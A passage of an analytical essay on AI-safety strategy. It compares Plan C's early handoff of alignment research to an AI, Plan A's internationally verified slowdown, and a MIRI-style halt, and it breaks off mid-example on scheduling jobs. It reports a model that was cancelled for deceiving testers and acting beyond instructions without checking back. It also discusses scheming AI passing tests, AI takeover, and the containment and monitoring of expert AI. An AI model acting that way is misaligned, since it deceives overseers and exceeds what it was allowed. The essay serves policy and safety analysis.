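Greenblatt guesses that the AI has a ">90%?" chance of managing this with only a small or moderate lead left, such as one month.

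The guess applies only if the company hands off to a good AI. For most of the essay, Greenblatt assumes that the company has dealt with scheming separately, although he considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. He assumes the same about other problems that could make tests misleading, such as adversaries tampering with the training data or the AI behaving differently because it knows people are testing it.

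The AI also has to be good at work that is hard to check, such as anticipating safety problems, choosing sensible priorities with little feedback, and knowing when to stop improving capability. Greenblatt hopes that an AI good enough at this work would produce successors that are better at it, which he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". People could then start with an imperfect AI. He is fairly confident that a basin like this exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. If the first AI isn't good enough, its successors could become less trustworthy with each generation.

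Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI may well be the most likely outcome of Plan C. That is compatible with Greenblatt's guess. If a bad handoff again counts as a failure, the plan fails more often than not when the company has less than about a 56% chance of getting a good AI, even if a good AI succeeds 90% of the time. They recommend the plan because they assume that nobody will provide enough time for anything much safer, and that waiting would leave the decision to a less responsible company.

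### Doing decades of work in three months

Some of the case for an early handoff rests on how much work the company has to get through. One published illustration of Greenblatt's argument supposes that a competitor is three months from setting off an intelligence explosion through software alone. The responsible company has to develop extremely powerful AI safely before then, which might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the normal rate. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the required speed-up is:

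25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 times, to 125 ÷ 0.25 = 500 times

People checking the research as it came out could never keep up at this speed. In the illustration, AI might help them supervise the work at perhaps ten times the usual pace, which would give them two and a half years of progress in three months. So the company would have to stop waiting for people to check the work, and rely on having trained an AI that isn't scheming.

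The illustration then estimates how much faster the AI could work without those delays. It could think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AI copies might make progress another 10 to 20 times as fast, and working around the clock another three times. Together, these would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast, and better coordination could add more. At that speed, the AI would have plenty of time even for 125 years of work.

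It is reasonably cautious to assume that a hundred times as many researchers produce only 10 to 20 times as much progress. The other numbers are easier to question. If the figure of 50 already compares an AI that runs all day with a person who works eight hours, the extra factor of three counts the same advantage twice. Greenblatt's essay suggests a speed of more than 30 times, and doesn't depend on reaching 50. At 30 times, with a factor of 10 for extra researchers and none for longer hours, the total is 300, which is enough to do 75 years of work in three months, but not 125.

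Extra researchers help much less with the questions Forethought worried about, where each idea depends on the one before, so the company can count only on the AI's speed and longer hours. Even if the AI worked 50 times as fast as a human researcher and for three times as many hours, it could do only about 37 years' worth of such work in three months.

Delays outside the AI's control matter even more. Suppose that 1% of a 25-year research programme consists of waiting for experiments, chips or human decisions that nobody can speed up. That waiting would take three months, so the company would miss its deadline even if the AI did everything else instantly. In a 125-year programme, such waiting could make up only 0.2% of the total. Alignment experiments are often quick, but those that train or study very capable models may not be.

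The estimate of 25 to 125 years is also little more than a guess, because nobody knows which discoveries the company would need. If a modest improvement in existing methods is enough, people might be able to check much of the work. The illustration also requires AI with conceptual judgment at least as good as a human expert's. An AI that made subtle mistakes would reach the wrong conclusion 300 times as fast. So the multipliers make it plausible that a good AI could do decades of research in three months if very little of the research has to wait, but they don't establish whether the company's AI is good enough.

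### How delay can force a more dangerous handoff

A company that spends too long on tests can leave its AI too little time to finish the remaining research before the lead runs out. Suppose that research would take 50 years at the normal rate, and the company's present AI could do it 400 times as fast. The AI would then take a month and a half, so a company with a three-month lead could spend up to a month and a half preparing for the handoff.

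| Lead remaining | Speed-up needed for 50 years of research | Is an AI with a speed-up of 400 fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 times | Yes |
| 2 months | 300 times | Yes |
| 1 month | 600 times | No |
| 2 weeks | About 1,300 times | No |

If the tests take two months, the present AI can no longer finish in time. The company needs a more capable model, but spending another two weeks on training it would double the required speed again. The company would also have less time to test the new model, which would be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. If that model were also too slow, the company would face the same choice with even less time.

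A theft can have the same effect as a delay. If a competitor stole the company's latest model and the company's lead fell from three months to one, the required speed-up would triple. Security is therefore part of preparing for handoff, alongside alignment research.

Companies can make the trap less likely by improving AI's conceptual reasoning early. A weaker model with good judgment might be ready for a handoff sooner, which would leave more time to test it and more time for its work afterwards. Companies have less commercial reason to improve conceptual reasoning than coding, so outside researchers could help by doing the kind of work Cotton-Barratt recommended in November. But better reasoning could also speed up capability research and help a scheming AI plan. If a company never means to hand off, or will do so on a fixed date whatever its AI is like, better reasoning helps less and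 may increase the danger.

The trap is a good reason to decide in advance how long to spend on tests, but it doesn't justify handing off to an AI that has failed them. In the example, a scheming AI would not do 50 years of useful safety research in a month and a half, so the company would gain nothing by meeting the deadline.

### Would a company give up the time?

Plan C depends on the leading company stopping. OpenAI showed that it would at least cancel a product when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions.

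Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a sacrifice for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had also been releasing models very quickly. It released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes the decision as the latest step in OpenAI's effort to slow the advance of AI.

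But the delay was shorter than the lead of two to nine months that the company would spend under Greenblatt's original Plan C. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra.

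Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from training better models or using its existing ones for research. The pause in Plan C has to apply inside the company, where the intelligence explosion would happen. OpenAI's actions in August are a more relevant example. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed down an earlier Astra model over its possible hacking abilities. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

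OpenAI chose to make these pauses, which affected development itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new safeguards to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the evidence about Astra. Even so, GPT-6 Astra was on sale in September. OpenAI's own analysis also showed that other models had taken up most of the computing power the company withdrew from Astra-class models. Under Plan C, the company would have to move that power to safety work, since progress on another model could bring the same danger.

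OpenAI has since supported stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also describes testing models' alignment and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them internally. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A requirement that applies during training would suit Plan C much better than one that applies only before release.

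GPT-6.1 Astra was a relatively easy case because it misbehaved in tests. At the threshold for handoff, a company might have a model that passes every test, customers who want it and a competitor two months behind. It would still have to stop, because a scheming model might pass the tests too. OpenAI's decisions make it more believable that a company would respond to visible problems, even when doing so sets it back, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would give up months of its lead over a danger it had not yet seen.

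### What an early failure would prevent

The illustration of early handoff treats a disaster after one month as no worse than one after six. But in those five extra months, something might make the handoff unnecessary. Companies could agree to slow down, a government could take drastic action, or the competitor could run into technical trouble. An early handoff to a scheming AI would end these chances.

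Suppose a company has a 60% chance of success if it hands off now, but only 50% if it waits five months and uses up more of its lead. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else resolves the danger, the chance that this happens within five months is about 23%. Waiting would then give a total chance of success of about 61%, counting both that possibility and a later handoff, so handing off early would no longer have an advantage. Handing off early would still be better if somebody else were less likely to resolve the danger, or if a competitor were closer behind.

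The company can influence those chances. Greenblatt and Larsen want it to use AI to gain time throughout the plan, and to tell the public if it catches an AI scheming. They say it should keep records that a government or competitor could verify, since either might suspect the company of staging the incident. They hope strong evidence could move the world from Plan C to something closer to Plan A. They also warn that governments might remain unconvinced or fail to coordinate, and that the company might then have to keep using AI systems it had repeatedly caught misbehaving.

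## Plan A and proposals to halt: making more time

Under Plan C, a company has only as much time as its lead allows. Governments could give every developer more time by agreeing to slow down together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story about such an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. Its writers give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

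In the story, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without intervention, but governments delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the story assumes the US government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it has reason to. The agreement therefore has to work between countries that don't trust each other.

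### From counting chips to handing over

| Year in the story | What governments do | What happens with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Declare and inspect chips, and pause new training | People keep using existing models |
| 2030 | Restart research in the open, under a shared ceiling on capability | Companies in many countries begin to catch up |
| 2032–2034 | Keep raising the ceiling together | AI and robots transform the economy |
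| 2035 | Stop raising the ceiling | AI matches top human experts in every field and works on alignment |
| 2038–2039 | Begin to trust AI systems with more | Alignment becomes a mature science |
| 2040 | Hand over some final powers and loosen the limits | Careful progress towards superintelligence resumes |

The deal begins with chips because they are hard to hide. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and the largest data centres are the size of small cities. Owners declare what they have bought, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Hamamoto reports that in the story inspectors can't trace about 1% of past sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images help the inspectors find half of these chips, and they offer money and amnesty for the rest. After a year, each side is confident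 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

Meanwhile, all new training stops. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that they run only existing models, and most other countries join the agreement before the year ends.

When training restarts in 2030, both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. Companies still develop and sell models, but they do so in data centres that the other country can inspect. They publish almost all their research, while customers' use of AI stays private. Publication lets outsiders check how each company trains its models and helps competitors catch up, so that no single company or president controls the best systems.

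In 2035 the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at the level of top human experts. Governments try to keep frontier AI in what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. Today's alignment methods might more or less work on such AI, but the plan doesn't depend on that. The AI runs in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for misconduct. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

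People then use the AI to work on alignment. They first test whether it does this research honestly, partly by deliberately creating misaligned models and studying them under tight control. Once they can trust it, they can put billions of copies to work. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, said he thought human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but found it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. If they fail, the pause can continue.

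Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over a few powers, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use those powers to seize control. Elected leaders and officials still make ordinary policy. Alexander suggests the AI could then take until 2100 to develop superintelligence if it needed that long, because the dangers of delay would be much smaller.

### What the extra years are for

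The added time lets people run alignment experiments that take months, start again with a different kind of AI if one proves unsafe, and debate which values to give AI systems. Forethought proposes putting off many of these questions, and Plan A provides time for expert AI to help answer them.

But gaining time in this way creates urgent work on welfare, law and security that a complete halt would not. In the story, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and most Americans later lose their jobs. The government pays every adult a dividend, funded by fees on computing power and robots, that starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035. Governments also have to stop people from using new technology to make weapons.

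Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, who doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic. Slower growth would shrink the dividend but also make the transition less abrupt, and it would not change the case for monitoring chips.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both think Plan A could fail even with ten years. Lifland's median estimate is that it would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% if companies raced at nearly full speed. That leaves a 28% risk, four times the 7% that Greenblatt gave in 2025 for his own version of Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

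### Jobs that have to come before the agreement

Governments can't sign a deal of this kind with much confidence until they can check compliance. Alexander says the monitoring technology for data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If the agreement is to start in early 2029, engineers should begin by early 2027. They may have less time, since Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

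Verification can begin before all of its tools are ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of tracking chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Later, devices on the chips could report their location remotely. Plan A uses the simple method first and pauses training while engineers improve the rest. This order makes sense because a ban on all training is much easier to check than a limit on what kind of AI a company may train.

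Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add only 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. He wants engineers to start work now on kits that restrict existing data centres to running models rather than training them, and on tools that let auditors check a company's work without seeing its secrets.

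AI could speed up some of this. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that AI could design better monitoring devices, search for hidden projects, or inspect private data and report only whether a company has complied. This work is well suited to AI that nobody fully trusts yet, because people can check much of it by having one team try to defeat what another has built. But inspectors still have to install the devices, and officials on both sides have to trust them.

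The AI Futures Project has also changed its view on whether an international deal or American regulation should come first. In the story, the deal precedes serious American regulation. In August 2026 the project wrote that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Slowing American companies should slow Chinese developers who rely on their work, as Greenblatt and Larsen also argued.

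Kokotajlo recommended one such rule to a US Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to about 10%. By Gan's formula, research would then run at about 45% of its normal speed, and a twelve-month window would last about 27 months. That would be long enough to build the monitoring technology, though with only about three months to spare if the work takes two years and starts when the rule does.

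### Why the authors don't want unlimited time

Plan A argues that fifty years would not be better than ten, mainly because the agreement is unlikely to last. Alexander points to arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the two countries stopped applying the last one in stages between 2023 and 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

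Lifland estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that a deal like Plan A will break down or lose much of its effect within five years, though he is very unsure. If the annual risk stayed constant, the total risk would reach about 60% after ten years and more than 90% after thirty. The annual risk might fall, because Plan A expects better technology, including reliable lie detectors, to make cheating harder. Still, anyone who plans to use the later years should do the most valuable work early.

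Some chips would also stay hidden under the agreement. Alexander writes that the authors expect to find 98.5% of chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, but Hamamoto checked this against the story and found that the main text puts the hidden share at no more than about 1%. The authors' model of a secret project uses a smaller share still, 0.25%, or about 500,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 out of about 200 million worldwide. Alexander says a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

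That decade depends heavily on how quickly AI methods improve. Carlsmith used an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system would have needed every AI chip in the world when the deal began, and that the hidden project can use whatever methods others publish. Then:

years until the hidden chips are enough = log₂(1 ÷ hidden share) × halving time in years

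| Hidden share | Halving every 8 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 13 years |
| 0.25% | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 17 years |

At the earlier pace, even the smallest of these projects would be ready in less than six years. Even cutting the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.25% would gain less than two years at that pace. To get a decade, governments have to slow improvements in methods as well as count chips.

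AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes slowing the discovery of better methods so that AI advances mostly through more computing power, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget a method. If companies have to publish their methods, they also have less reason to spend money on finding them. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic objected that this overstates the effect, because the first company to use a new method would still have an advantage. Another commenter described a podcast on which Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, heard the related argument that the chance to publish would motivate researchers more than secrecy does. Dean found it compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

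Another critic doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to decide whether an Indian company had published enough about a new training method, while also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. In his scenario, everyone has copied the method by the time the agency acts. He guessed that regulators could slow progress by no more than half. If so, a project with 0.25% of the chips would still need over eleven years, but one with 1.5% would need only eight, so the plan would have little or no margin.

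As AI gets cheaper to train, the agreement eventually becomes impossible to enforce. If university equipment were enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to search far more than large data centres. A sudden discovery could make this happen early. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argued that such discoveries have rarely worked with much less computing power than the leading companies use. That makes such a discovery unlikely in any given year, but the chance adds up over a long pause.

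Alexander also argues against waiting too long because delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that AI might help them prevent. He sees this as a reason to limit caution to decades rather than centuries.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres throughout the agreement. In the story, total computing power grows about 300-fold, from about 200 million H100 equivalents in early 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that this is "dry tinder". If the agreement failed, countries would resume the race with far more computing power, and an intelligence explosion would go much faster than it would have without the deal.

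Plan A puts each country's new data centres where its rival can reach them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the Americans and Canadians move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys the chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. A country that breaks the agreement therefore loses the computing power it would need to profit from doing so.

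This would remove much of the danger if both sides carried it out, but each would have to destroy enormously valuable equipment during a crisis. It would also need the consent of the host countries. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in a place chosen because it is easy for the United States to attack.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, answers Davidson differently. It argues that the danger of a renewed race depends on how much people know about alignment when it starts, and that they should know more after several years of the agreement, so a faster explosion might not be more dangerous. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how much of those years people spent on alignment research.

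### The case for stopping first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather the world not enter the window. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without the risk of extinction, war or misuse. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. MIRI's leaders hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence could then solve alignment.

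Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work. He expects that people who use AI to work on alignment will tend to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people with powerful AI at hand are unlikely to accept this. He hopes Plan A would produce warning signs clear enough to make governments stop.

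The AI Futures Project considers a halt, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative to Plan A. Under Plan S, governments ban research into better AI methods, and such research becomes as taboo as human cloning. Progress continues in secret, but at a tenth of its former speed or less. The project says Plan S might be better than Plan A because it is simpler, so well-meaning officials have fewer chances to get it wrong.

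They still prefer Plan A because they think it would leave people better prepared if the deal failed. If the deal collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would have spent much of that time using better AI for alignment research, while a halt would have yielded three years of work by people and today's models. The halt does better if it lasts, or if work with more capable AI is as misleading as Soares fears. The choice therefore depends on how long governments can cooperate and how far AI can be trusted to help.

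One commenter proposed making a halt harder to reverse by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. He thought that even if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. One of Plan A's authors replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few chips. The commenter expected spies to find such a project, and pointed out that chips tend to wear out after about five years.

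### Better researchers instead of better AI

A halt gives people time, but they still have to solve alignment. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that human enhancement is meant to help them do that. If everyone were much less intelligent, he wrote, nobody would be discussing the dangers of AI, so much more intelligent people might see options that nobody can see now. He compared making an irreversible decision before people are enhanced to making one while drunk or tired.

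A Plan A author doubted that greater intelligence would have such a reliable effect, because many people at the leading AI companies are already very intelligent and enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner. He also thought that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years, because most people would accept the technology only after the first enhanced children had grown up.

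A small group of enhanced researchers could be ready sooner, but this would still take decades. A commenter who had written an article arguing for editing the genes of adults later called it "very overly optimistic". He thought genetic changes made before birth would probably become possible within a couple of decades. If the method worked in 2036 and the first children began research at 25, they would start in 2061. At Lifland's rate of decline, an agreement that began in 2029 would have about a 4% chance of still working well by then. Supporters of a halt therefore need either a much more durable agreement or a faster kind of enhancement.

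Brain emulation might be faster. Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could think at the speed of an AI, and people would not have to trust an AI's judgment on work they couldn't check. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes an estimate, made with "very low confidence", of three to five years from the arrival of fairly powerful AI. The estimate assumes a huge amount of AI labour, perhaps trillions of dollars, and the use of government powers to speed up the project.

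Even if the estimate is right, emulation would take too long to help in a short window. A company with a nine-month lead would still have at least three-quarters of the project left when the lead ran out, and an unfinished emulation can't do alignment research. The five-year pause in Plan A is barely long enough, and only if the project starts near the beginning. The work might also take much longer than estimated. One commenter argued that making simulated cells behave like real ones is a bigger obstacle than mapping the brain's connections.

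The estimate is also a problem for the halt-first position, because the estimate depends on powerful AI, which a halt would prevent. If people halt before AI is powerful enough to help, they have to develop brain emulation mostly by themselves, and nobody in this debate estimates that this would take three to five years. The roadmap instead suggests keeping AI under control, using it to find out how to avoid scheming, and only then using the more trustworthy AI for enhancement. So emulation may be more practical as a project within Plan A than as a way to avoid relying on AI. Working out what evidence would justify spending trillions on emulation could be done earlier and would cost less.

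### Whether China and the United States would agree

Plan A argues that China would accept the agreement because it has the same fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would be better for it than losing. One critic objected that this treats China as a single person, when the agreement might enrich ordinary Chinese people while weakening the leaders who have to sign it. Another commenter answered that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first.

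Agreeing on terms could be harder than agreeing to a deal in principle. Some critics expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind and the United States to reject any deal that lets China catch up. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz concedes that there may then be no terms acceptable to both, but he notes that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis changed what people would accept. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares the situation with the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The arguments against a deal seem no stronger now than they were then, but a real nuclear agreement took many years, and there may not be that much time to reach one on AI.

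Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries spied on each other, yet hundreds of their officials kept in constant touch about shared plans. He expects Plan A to look more like that than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. If so, regular contact between officials is another thing that has to begin before the agreement.

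### Where monitoring ends and judgment begins

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay from a project called Algorism, argues that monitoring can produce evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether missing chips are an accounting error or part of a secret project, and whether a company's safety case is sound. In the failures that the AI Futures Project itself imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to companies, or leaders explain the warnings away because they want to continue.

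Defenders of the plan would probably reply that it relies on incentives rather than good character, since a country that cheats loses its chips. The essay accepts this for deliberate cheating. But an official who honestly misreads an ambiguous result doesn't think he is cheating, so the threat doesn't deter him. The essay's remedy is a code of conduct for decision-makers, which seems weak because the same wishful thinking could persuade them that they were following it.

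This objection is stronger against Plan A than against a halt. Every time governments raise the ceiling, they have to decide whether the next level is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues have shown how easily such a judgment can go wrong. Under a halt, inspectors would mostly need to know whether anyone is training a new model, but officials would also have to decide which research to ban. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks slowing progress tenfold would require "fairly massive and intrusive" AI-assisted surveillance, and that the line between forbidden and legitimate work would cause constant disputes.

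### Who would gain power

The technologist Ramez Naam objects that Plan A would lead to authoritarian government despite good intentions, and that its controls violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that democracies already restrict many activities without becoming dictatorships, and that the plan includes many safeguards. Kokotajlo adds that the alternative is also dangerous, because a president or chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could use it to win any political struggle at home.

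These replies justify some controls, but they don't show that governments would keep to the ones in the plan. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan doesn't address the possibility of a government taking over the AI companies, although American law might allow it and many voters dislike those companies. A takeover would make it easier to enforce limits on training. It would also put the best AI under one leader's control, which the plan is meant to prevent by publishing research and letting competitors catch up.

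A halt avoids creating many expert AI systems that anyone could misuse, but it gives more power to whoever polices research. One commenter wanted to forbid AI researchers from sharing discoveries. A Plan A author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter added that if only officials in Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient method, each government could secretly use it.

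### If superintelligence is not near

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a deep disagreement between people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A, because if Lee is right, the plan would have real drawbacks and no real benefits.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he doesn't know which side is right. He proposes that both sides agree now on a list of events, such as a severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. People who expect no such events should find this easy to accept. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. The events might also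 come too late if AI automates its own development before it causes mass unemployment.

Uncertainty about how soon superintelligence will arrive is a better argument against signing the agreement today than against preparing for it. A few billion dollars spent on monitoring devices would be a small loss if superintelligence is far away. If it is near, governments without those devices may be unable to slow down even when they want to.

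### The talks and the bill of autumn 2026

The US and China have begun talks on AI, but these are far from Plan A. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

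Neither country has agreed to declare its chips or admit inspectors, the first steps in Plan A. The dialogue could still become the regular contact Kokotajlo describes. IFP recommends that the US government use it to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Officials could do this before their leaders decide whether to slow AI development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill is closer to MIRI's proposed halt than to Plan A, but an American law can't stop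 development in China, so on its own it would gain only the time Chinese developers took to catch up.

In November, Casar made a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, the process Plan A most aims to slow. The ban would fit the Plan A team's newer idea of starting with American companies and then inviting China to follow. It would also need much of the same monitoring, because an inspector who sees only that a data centre is busy can't tell whether its AI is serving customers or developing better AI.

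## How the length of the period changes the order of jobs

Plan C would give a company a few months for its most important jobs, while Plan A would give governments about ten years. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants AI development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Making a stockpile that takes thirty months to complete could be one of the first jobs in a ten-year period, but in a three-month period most of the stockpile would come too late.

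This section compares six jobs: alignment research, software repair, biodefence stockpiles, treaty verification, brain emulation, and decision advice (using AI to help people reason, negotiate and choose well). The values, durations and probabilities are illustrative, except where a named person or organisation estimated them.

### How long each job takes

A simple formula separates the part of a job that AI can speed up from the part it can't:

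T = s + w ÷ k

Here T is the total duration and s is the fixed delay. The rest of the work would take time w at normal speed, and AI makes it k times faster. The formula assumes the two parts happen one after the other.

| Job (illustrative months) | s | w | T if k = 1 | T if k = 10 | T if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision advice | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Alignment research | 1 | 60 | 61 | 7 | 1.6 |
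| Software repair | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Treaty verification | 10 | 40 | 50 | 14 | 10.4 |
| Biodefence stockpiles | 30 | 6 | 36 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| Brain emulation | 30 | 1,200 | 1,230 | 150 | 42 |

Alignment research has no natural end, so the table counts only the work needed to trust one new generation of models. The treaty figures give 14 months at a speed-up of ten, which is within Alexander's estimate of one to two years for monitoring technology. The brain emulation figures give three and a half years at a speed-up of 100, and were chosen to fit the very uncertain estimate of three to five years in the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

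The order of jobs from shortest to longest changes when AI speeds up the work. At normal speed, software repair is the quickest job in the table, and alignment research takes more than four times as long. At a speed-up of 100, alignment research takes less than half as long as software repair, because AI can speed up almost all of the research.

As the speed-up k grows, w ÷ k shrinks towards zero and the fixed delay determines which jobs fit into the period. At a speed-up of ten, only decision advice fits into three months. Alignment research and software repair also fit into a year, and everything except brain emulation fits into ten years. At a speed-up of 100, alignment research fits into three months, treaty verification barely fits into a year, and brain emulation fits into ten years, but the stockpile still takes thirty months.

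An early start can therefore be worth more than better AI. Increasing the AI's speedup from 10 times to 100 times would shorten treaty verification from 14 months to 10.4. If engineers instead finished six months of the fixed delay before the window opened, the job would take only eight more months with the slower AI.

### Choosing an order without knowing the closing date

The order of jobs matters because people don't know when the period will end, and each job they do first makes the others more likely to come too late. If they knew the exact date, they could pick the most valuable set of jobs that fitted, and the order within that set wouldn't matter as long as they finished everything.

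The simplest assumption is that the window is equally likely to close in any month, however long it has already lasted. If h is the monthly closing rate, the window lasts 1 ÷ h months on average, and the chance that it is still open after t months is e^(−ht). If the average is three months, the window has a 72% chance of lasting at least one month and a 19% chance of lasting at least five.

Suppose a company has two jobs with values v₁ and v₂ and durations p₁ and p₂. It does one at a time, and gets a job's value only if it finishes before the window closes. The expected values of the two orders are:

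job 1 first: v₁e^(−hp₁) + v₂e^(−h(p₁ + p₂))

job 2 first: v₂e^(−hp₂) + v₁e^(−h(p₁ + p₂))

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging shows that job 1 should go first if it has the higher score on this formula:

score = v·e^(−hp) ÷ (1 − e^(−hp))

The same rule works for a longer list. If a job comes directly before one with a higher score, swapping the two raises the total, so the best order runs from highest score to lowest. When h is close to zero, 1 − e^(−hp) is almost equal to hp, so the jobs rank by v ÷ p, their value per month.

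These rules come from research on factory scheduling. Wayne Smith published the v ÷ p rule in 1956, for a machine that does one job at a time when each job has its own penalty for waiting. Operations researchers usually credit the version with exponential terms to Michael Rothkopf's work of 1966. In that version, a job's value shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time while it waits, which is mathematically the same as a constant chance that the window closes.

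Imagine that job A is worth 10 and takes four months, while job B is worth 2 and takes one month:

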